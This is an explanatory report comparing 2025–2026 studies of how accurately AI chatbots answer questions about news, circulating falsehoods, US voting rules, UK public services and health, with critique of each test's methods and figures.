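The American startup Forum AI tested newer models with NewsBench, which it launched in May 2026. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and everyday consumer topics, and graded 12,542 answers. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

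Some of these errors were serious. Gemini put the increase in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas at 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, although its source had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Other errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. NewsBench counts any verifiable error, whereas the EBU's 20% covers only inaccuracies that could materially mislead. Including minor inaccuracies raises the EBU's figure to 48% of answers, well above NewsBench's 30%. Newer models may explain the gap, but the questions, languages and graders also differed.

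The graders were language models. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company drew up criteria with specialists, had them apply the criteria to real chatbot answers, and revised the wording wherever reasonable experts disagreed. The company then adjusted the graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The experts include former cabinet officials, economists and journalists from both American parties.

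The judges and the experts agreed on 86% of verdicts and differed on about one in seven. The 30% figure is too low if the judges mostly missed errors, and too high if they mostly marked correct claims as wrong. They can't have wrongly faulted many of ChatGPT's answers, since they found errors in only 9% of them. An AI judge also has to recall or look up the correct figure, and it may fail at this for the same reasons as the chatbot it is grading.

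Claude had the best average source quality in the test but made errors in four out of ten answers. One of Forum AI's "sharpest findings" was that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. This may be because detailed answers contain more claims, and one wrong claim is enough to fail an answer.

The headline figure was that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a story from the news agency Bloomberg published in The Star. So more than half of the election answers failed without any factual error that the judges found. Citing a state-controlled outlet, as Claude did when it cited the Chinese tabloid Global Times on what form of government the United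 States has, can be a weakness without making the answer false.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth. The second statement addresses the charge of bias but not the 41% error rate. Asking for the data is reasonable, because a company can contest an AI judge's findings only if it can see which claims the judge marked as false. The other three companies did not comment.

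### Do the broadcasters' interests distort the result?

The broadcasters' stake in the news business could have made them grade too harshly, and the EBU used the study to press regulators to act. But the setup was fairly generous to the chatbots. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block chatbots from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Each broadcaster's project team also checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and was correctly classified, and the central team checked again. These checkers worked for the broadcasters too, but they were looking for overstated faults.

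The objection hardly applies to the plain factual errors, because anyone can check how long the astronauts were in space, or whether a link is missing or a web address invented. A different objection applies to the 72% figure for Gemini's sourcing. The broadcasters' instruction to use their own reporting may have caused some of the behaviour they then marked down.

The judgements about tone and context are more open to dispute. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because some readers would call the same measures inadequate and might think the word "positive" came from NOS. A broadcaster with a duty of impartiality has good reason to care about this, but most readers would hardly notice. CBC would prefer chatbots to cite public broadcasters and other media directly instead of Wikipedia. That would certainly benefit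 CBC, and it may well benefit readers too.

Graders could also differ in how strictly they separated "some" issues from "significant" ones. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Chatbots may be worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that differences between graders probably played a part. The 45% figure could therefore have been several points higher or lower with other graders.

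Forum AI also has an interest in the result. It wants expert judgment to shape how AI systems learn, and a finding that chatbots fall short makes its service look more necessary.

Academic researchers have less to gain from the results. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and their colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best chatbots, including Grok, which came last in NewsBench, answered about 95% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points. That would leave even the best at around 80%, not far from the broadcasters' result, although the two tests measured different things.

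More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot's search missed the relevant pages or because it answered from a page on the same topic that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, because the chatbots often used English pages instead. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site. The researchers marked this wrong because the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. However, the English site's range of 10% to 12% circulates widely, and the test does not establish which figure is right.

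## Answers about false claims in circulation

Consumer groups and broadcasters mostly ask chatbots ordinary questions and count the errors. NewsGuard and Full Fact have also started with claims already in circulation that they know to be false, such as a faked photograph or an invented quotation, and counted how often chatbots repeat them. This makes grading simpler, because the tester knows in advance what a wrong answer will contain. But the rate applies only to questions about falsehoods, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general. It also isn't a hallucination rate, because a chatbot that repeats a rumour has usually found it somewhere rather than made it up.

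### NewsGuard's monitor

In each round of NewsGuard's AI False Claims Monitor, analysts test 10 or 11 chatbots on 10 false claims about topics in the news, using three versions of each claim. In the neutral version, the analyst asks whether the claim is true. In the leading version, the analyst treats it as true and asks for details, and in the malicious version, the analyst asks for help spreading it, for example by writing a news article. With 10 chatbots, a round produces 300 answers, in which the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or declines to answer. Sadeghi's *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (2024), an early NewsGuard audit, used the same three versions and found that chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites in a third of their answers.

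One false claim in the August 2025 round was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". It appeared in a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and included an AI-generated recording presented as his voice. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Some linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, as their source.

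The Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). At the time, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed on such claims 24% of the time, counting abstentions as failures.

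The table shows the overall results of five rounds.

| Round | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | Over 28% | Not published with the rate | Not published with the rate |

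The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026, apparently its latest round. The public page for that round doesn't give a rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report.

These rates combine two kinds of harm. A chatbot that answers a neutral question with a false claim misleads the user. If it writes a fake news story on request, the user isn't misled, but people who read the story later may be. Most users don't want to spread falsehoods, so the rate for neutral questions alone would be more useful to them.

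News reports have also overstated the result. In the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, Desmarais (2025) wrote that the leading chatbots give "fake information in one in three answers", but that rate applies only to prompts about claims that NewsGuard chose because they were false.

### Why the rate rose in 2025

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated a false claim in response to 35% of prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of prompts for which they debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both could rise because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, which they had done for 31% of prompts in August 2024. NewsGuard also reports a failure rate that includes these abstentions, which fell from 49% to 35%.

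The end of abstentions accounts for about half of the 17-point rise, according to a rough calculation that assumes the chatbots would have answered the prompts they declined as badly as the others. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts and made false claims on 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. At that rate, answering every prompt would have raised the overall rate from 18% to 26%. The end of abstentions accounts for more of the rise if the chatbots had been declining the prompts they were most likely to get wrong.

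A drop in abstentions can't easily explain the whole rise in repeated false claims. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no abstentions to replace with false answers. A year later it repeated false claims 47% of the time, which alone adds almost five points to the ten-chatbot average.

Web search is another likely cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies had given their chatbots web access and made them answer more prompts, and that both changes improved some answers but spread falsehoods in others. In the Grosu case, for example, a chatbot that could search found websites presenting the recording as real. Without search, it would probably have known nothing about the recording.

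The rate also depends on which claims are chosen. Each claim supplies a tenth of the prompts, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats in all three versions adds ten points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of only 20%. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, the headline would have been a rise from 18% to 20%. NewsGuard attributed June's high rate to fast-moving events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false claims spread before chatbots could find accurate reporting. The monitor is therefore good evidence that chatbots regularly repeat false news claims, but weak evidence of a trend.

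NewsGuard usually publishes only combined rates, but for August 2025 it published a rate for each chatbot. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that Inflection's Pi repeated false claims most often, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%, ChatGPT and Meta AI at 40% each, Gemini at 17% and Claude at 10%. Each chatbot answered 30 prompts, so Claude gave three bad answers and Gemini five. That gap is too small to mean much, but Pi's 17 bad answers are clearly worse.

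Results also depend on the language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, repeated the audit in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting both false claims and abstentions as failures. NewsGuard staff suggest a reason in an article for Lawfare. When mainstream outlets hardly cover a topic, or coverage is split between languages, a chatbot has few pages to draw on, so a handful of unreliable ones can determine the answer.

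NewsGuard takes the monitor's claims from data it sells to AI developers, so in effect it is measuring a problem that it offers to solve. That could encourage it to choose claims that chatbots are likely to get wrong, and to put the doubling in the headline instead of the improvement in the broader rate. Outsiders also can't easily check the overall rates. A developer that bought the data would have many of the correct answers in advance, so a better score might not mean a better chatbot.

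### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the tool people would otherwise use. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines. They wrote two questions about each of 15 falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and put all 30 questions to each tool.

Many of the questions contained false premises. When Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots identified the false premise. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Gemini's answer, which traced the claim to "a Russian disinformation campaign".

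Overall, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, fell in between. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%.

NPR's pass rule was lenient towards the search engines. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it led to false information, so a page with one accurate article among several false ones passed, even though a user might have clicked on a false one. The chatbots still did better, but both rates are based on the same 15 falsehoods, and a different 15 could change the gap.

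The AI-written summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links below them, but still debunked most of the falsehoods. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of them were right. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo fell between the two.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair when estimating how often AI Overviews are wrong in everyday use, but it matters less to someone who has just seen the monastery story on social media and wants to know whether it is true. The second is about what should count as a pass, and links are little help to a user who never opens them. Microsoft replied that its AI answers rely on search results and that users should check the sources.

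Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, was impressed. He told NPR that "you would be ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine. He often starts with a chatbot or Google's AI Mode when a subject is new to him, partly because they can find debunks in other languages.

The chatbots still made sourcing errors. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding, the same kind of forgery as the Grosu report. Such forgeries are hard for users to detect because a respected name makes a claim look already checked.

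The 7% failure rate is far below the 28% in NewsGuard's January round, but the difference doesn't show that chatbots improved between January and the summer. The two tests used different claims and different sets of chatbots, and the monitor includes malicious prompts.

### Before and after a fact check

NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it has already debunked. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims its reporters were still checking, then asked again after it had published the fact check. The reporters worded each question neutrally, as a reader might.

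In the first five months Full Fact identified 39 "major AI errors". Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it. Many entries cover more than one model, and the 33 early ones contain 60 wrong answers. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 and ChatGPT in nine. These counts can't give an error rate because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked.

Most of the errors concerned images and video. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of the window as real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it first. Those details would make the answer more convincing to a user,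 but they did not describe the Glasgow fire.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled a real video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A test that counted only the false claims that chatbots repeat would miss this kind of error, which could lead people to disbelieve true reports.

Some chatbots answered the main question correctly but added a false claim. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

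Chatbots often corrected their answers after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture did so. Grok also stopped treating an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real, and one Gemini model dropped its false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models continued to say that an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was genuine. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

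Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that nobody checked, and chatbots' answers vary from day to day, so some of the corrections might have happened anyway. But the citations make it fairly clear that the fact checks caused at least some of them. The models found the new articles through web search, so their answers could change within days without retraining.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who tested models on false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest. That difference may overstate the effect of fact-checking, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reporters may have covered too. An exploratory analysis in the study suggests corrections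 can also affect later answers by entering a model's training data.

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers gave models the fact checks directly. They asked 15 models to judge more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each kind of verdict equal weight. When the researchers added summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles to the prompts, the best setup scored 0.90, up from 0.27 without them. They conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. But the summaries must often have contained PolitiFact's own verdict on the claim, which a model only had to repeat. The result therefore shows that models can use a fact check, but not how well they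 would do on a claim that nobody has checked.

People are most likely to ask a chatbot about a viral picture in its first hours, before fact-checkers have published anything the chatbot could find.

### What OpenAI and Google objected to

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but objected that Full Fact had queried the models through the developer interface, which differs from the ChatGPT that consumers use, and had given them links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The second objection is fair for the visual claims, since a model that can't open a post has to judge a picture it hasn't seen. But ordinary users paste links too, and a chatbot that can't see the picture should say so instead of vouching for it.

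Google said that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a channel that few people use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Two of the three Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, were from an older generation, but 3.1 Pro was from the newest at the time and still appears in seven of the 33 early entries. Google's retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. By then, the website could use published fact checks, which the models in the original test could not. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

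Full Fact used the developer interface because outsiders can't tell which version of a model someone gets in an app. The interface let it choose three Gemini models and record which one made each error. It didn't do the same for the others, and asked for ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a particular model.

### Ten weeks of the same questions

Full Fact's second study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, instead of following new claims. Some questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed subjects such as asylum support. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the study covered five models. They appear to have been Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named the same week in *Beş yapay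 zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a story by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand on five criteria:

| Criterion | What the graders looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims, no hallucinations and a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, admitted uncertainty, and fact kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning where it may be out of date |
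| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

Daily questioning is most useful for testing consistency, because a user who gets a wrong answer on Sunday may have no sign that Monday's would be right. Despite the study's title, Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

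The results were much better than in the August study. Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. The most likely explanation is that chatbots can find official pages and old fact checks on long-running subjects, but not on a picture posted that morning. The October questions also didn't require a model to identify an image.

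The remaining weaknesses resembled those in Which?'s tests. Some answers presented old policies or figures as current. Others gave a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a legal right.

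## Voting rules and public services

Questions about how to vote usually have an official answer, but it varies between US states and can change from one election to the next. A voter who acts on a wrong answer may miss a deadline and lose the chance to vote. Many people ask on Election Day, when they have only hours to discover a mistake. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of early autumn were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

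### The ISD test

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers about ten states for the ISD test. Half the answers were in Spanish. They tested the default free models of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. A quarter of the questions were leading ones about fraud and similar controversies. The rest were ordinary, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Texas?" The table shows the results for the 900 English answers to ordinary questions.

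| Grade | Share of answers | What such an answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | Utah voters must put a four-digit ID number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without one after checking the signature |
| Incomplete | 16% | The answer says which ID a voter needs, but not that a voter without it can cast a provisional ballot |
| Outdated | 6% | Arizona voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a mismatched signature (for 2026 it was five calendar days) |
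| Inaccurate | 6% | Election Day is 4 November 2026 (it was 3 November) |

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could meaningfully mislead a voter. The real share could be higher, because the 12% excludes incomplete answers, some of which could also cause someone to lose their vote. It could also be lower, because the 12% includes answers whose only error was in a side remark irrelevant to the question.

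Some of the errors were far more dangerous than others. An Arizona voter who relied on the old signature deadline would have thought it was Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real one. All six models also said that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. Someone who believed this before voting would only have taken more care over the date. Several answers wrongly suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot. Doing so can carry criminal penalties in some states.

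The same model could explain a rule in one answer and omit it from the next. Of 12 answers to questions specifically about Utah's ID number, 10 mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail there, the number came up nine times and the signature check only four times. So voters who ask about the rule mostly get all of it, but they have to know it exists to ask.

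The models differed widely:

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Claude) | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta AI) | 61% | 23 points |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly ahead in English. The other four are too close to rank, because each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, so a five-point difference is just seven or eight answers. GPT-5.5 was also the most expensive model to query, at about 17.5 cents an answer, compared with 1.7 cents for DeepSeek. The study tested only models that free users get, including GPT-5.5, yet De la Fuente and colleagues infer from these results that voters who don't pay for a subscription are likely to get worse guidance.

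The choice of chatbot matters more in some states than in others. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and all except Gemini gave the old signature deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. If so, a second chatbot would probably have repeated the mistake. In Ohio, the models' scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so asking a second chatbot would have been more useful.

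### What the links reveal

The test found no clear relationship between the reliability of answers and the number of links they contained or the share of those links that were official. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely on both measures. GPT-5.5 gave 867 links, the fewest of any model, and 95% of them led to government websites. Gemini gave the most, 2,648, of which only 38% did.

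An answer without links is a warning sign. Only a third of such answers were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The model had probably not searched the web and was answering from its training alone.

### The same questions in Spanish

Across the six models, 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from answers that were correct but omitted something a voter needed or stated it vaguely. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was also higher in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English.

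One of the largest gaps between Spanish and English answers was on the basic question of whether people can vote by mail in a given state. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 77% of the English ones. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Literal translation made some answers worse, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices.

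De la Fuente and colleagues considered whether their own grading had caused the gap. Analysts compared 300 answers side by side, taken from the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most. Missing web searches are another possible cause. On the leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones. If the models also skipped the search more often on ordinary questions in Spanish, that would explain part of the gap.

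### Leading questions about fraud

The models did much better on leading questions, and almost equally well in both languages. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They agreed with it in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining answers took no clear position. Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers, and Gemini in 18%. De la Fuente and colleagues point to similar findings from the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute.

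The choice of claims probably helped, because journalists and fact-checkers have written about voting machines and the 2020 election for years, giving the models many corrections to draw on. The researchers call the result a best-case scenario and warn that it may not hold for new or very local rumours, or in long conversations where the user keeps arguing.

Some of the leading questions also contained no clear falsehood to refute. Five of the six models failed on a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. One of the two questions on that subject began with a real case, the illegal collection of ballots in a 2018 congressional race. The other was about how many elections might have been affected without anyone finding out, which nobody can know. A cautious answer to either may have been the most accurate.

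### The October test and Anthropic's explanation

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a larger test closer to the election. By late October it had collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were popular Google autocomplete suggestions, used verbatim. They covered candidates and likely winners as well as voting rules.

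In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), Gardner reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. She puts the share that could mislead a voter at 5.9%, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. This second figure is the better measure of harm, since many wrong details don't change what a voter does. The 13.9% is close to the 12% in the ISD test, but the tests used different questions and products, so the agreement could be partly luck.

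The chatbots differed widely on voting too. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

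Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The company had already said that its election pop-ups, which send users to a voting information site, do not appear through the developer interface, as Angwin, Nelson and Palta reported in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). But a pop-up doesn't correct the answer beside it, and if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards can explain little of Claude's error rate. Separate figures for the two channels, from the same questions on the same days, would show whether the explanation is right.

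In the October test, Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer in 32% of cases, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't misinform voters, but it leaves them to find the official page on their own. When Spanish questions did get answers, only 15% of the links to official sources led to a page in Spanish.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, written for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots the harder task of listing the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. They analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. ChatGPT included a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district.

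The chatbots often took their mistakes from a website that appeared to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partners that supplied election information, but significant errors still appeared. A full guide contains many names and offices, so it has far more room for error than an answer about one deadline. These results are therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle simple questions, but a voter who takes such a guide to the polling station relies on all of it.

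### What a comparison with 2024 can show

The best-known earlier test took place in January 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They put 26 questions to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and rated the 130 answers. In 51% of the answers, a majority of the raters found inaccuracies. GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers inaccurate.

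Some of the errors were basic. According to Llama 2, Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. None of the five models' answers mentioned that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at polling places. Gemini's answer to a user in 19121, the postcode for a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, was that no voting precinct had that code.

The drop from 51% in 2024 to 12% in the ISD test is large, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 models apparently answered without searching the web, while the 2026 models could look up current rules. In 2024, raters voted on each answer, whereas ISD's analysts compared each one with a reference answer. ISD also graded omissions separately, and some of them might have counted as inaccuracies in 2024. Meta called the 2024 analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the chatbot Meta offered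 the public. That objection was reasonable for Llama 2, though other companies did build chatbots on it.

So the comparison can't show how much any particular chatbot improved. The large drop suggests that chatbots now get voting rules wrong less often, and web search is a likely reason. But their answers still miss changes in the law. In 2024, four of the five models gave Nevada registration deadlines weeks before the election, even though the state had introduced same-day registration in 2019. In 2026, models frequently answered that a witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot had to be a registered voter in the state or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024.

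In both years, chatbots were also better at answering false claims than at explaining procedures. The only 2024 question for which every rater accepted all five answers was about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) offers a closer comparison because one organisation tested the same two products twice. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from Google's AI search contained a verifiable factual error. In January and February 2026, neither product's answers contained any.

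Google's zero is less impressive because, in early February, the company began replacing its written summaries on election questions with plain lists of links, which contain almost no claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round were lists of links. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the reply mentioned making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a chatbot can make up a company's reasons.

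ChatGPT's zero errors in the second round are better evidence of progress, although that round covered three states instead of six. But that figure excludes omissions. ChatGPT left out candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39% of all its answers mentioned the state's official election website. Someone who asks how to register could get correct instructions without learning where to do it. ChatGPT also made factual mistakes about voting in the later ISD and October tests.

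### Benefits, taxes and other British services

Journalists, campaigners and fact-checkers all publish guidance on elections that a chatbot can find, but few of them write about subjects such as maternity grants. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, a test of questions on such subjects, which the researchers built for the Open Data Institute from the British government's website, gov.uk.

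The researchers copied 2,781 pages and had a language model write questions and reference answers from them. The questions came from imaginary people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK, and the researchers used posts from Reddit and other forums to make the wording sound natural. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. Three people checked the same sample of 100, less than half a per cent of the total. Some of the unchecked reference answers may therefore be wrong, and a chatbot could lose marks for answering those questions correctly.

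The researchers then tested 11 models with a version of FActScore, a method that splits an answer into separate claims and measures how many of them a trusted text supports. The models were generally accurate, but each had what the researchers call a long tail, a minority of answers that scored far worse than the rest. Responses such as "I don't know" were also rare, so a user who got one of the poor answers would often have had no warning.

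The Open Data Institute gives examples of the harm such answers could do. Llama 3.1 8B answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, an error that could lead to needless stress and legal fees. GPT-OSS-20B answered that only the guardian of a child who has died can claim Guardian's Allowance, which is actually for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Qwen3-32B's reply to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

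All three are small models that anyone can download and run. They matter more to public bodies that want to build their own assistants than to users of the main consumer chatbots, who are unlikely to encounter them. The institute notes that small models often matched larger ones at a lower cost, and advises governments not to tie themselves to one supplier. That advice is based on overall results, so a department that followed it would still need to check how bad a cheap model's worst answers are.

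Shorter answers were less accurate. The Open Data Institute says that models which wrote less sometimes drew on information from across the web instead of focusing on official guidance. The scoring method may also contribute. If one of an answer's 20 claims is wrong, the answer is 95% accurate. A shorter version that keeps five of those claims, including the wrong one, is 80% accurate, although it contains no new error. Some of the unsupported statements may also have been correct, since a claim can be true without appearing on gov.uk.

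Some questions have no correct short answer until the user supplies more information. A small charity asked when its tax return was due, and Qwen3-32B gave the standard Self Assessment deadline. The right return and date depend on the charity's legal form, but the model did not request this information.

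## Health questions

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine. Bad advice can delay treatment or encourage dangerous treatments, so health researchers often grade answers for safety as well as accuracy. Two studies published in 2026 made alarming headlines. An audit in BMJ Open found that half of the chatbots' answers were problematic, and an Oxford trial found that people who used a chatbot to assess symptoms did no better than people who didn't. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced.

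### The BMJ Open audit

In February 2025, Tiller and six colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek the same 50 questions for *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). There were ten questions in each of five fields where misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half were closed questions such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", which usually have one correct answer. The others were open questions that call for a list, such as "Which are the best steroids for building muscle?"

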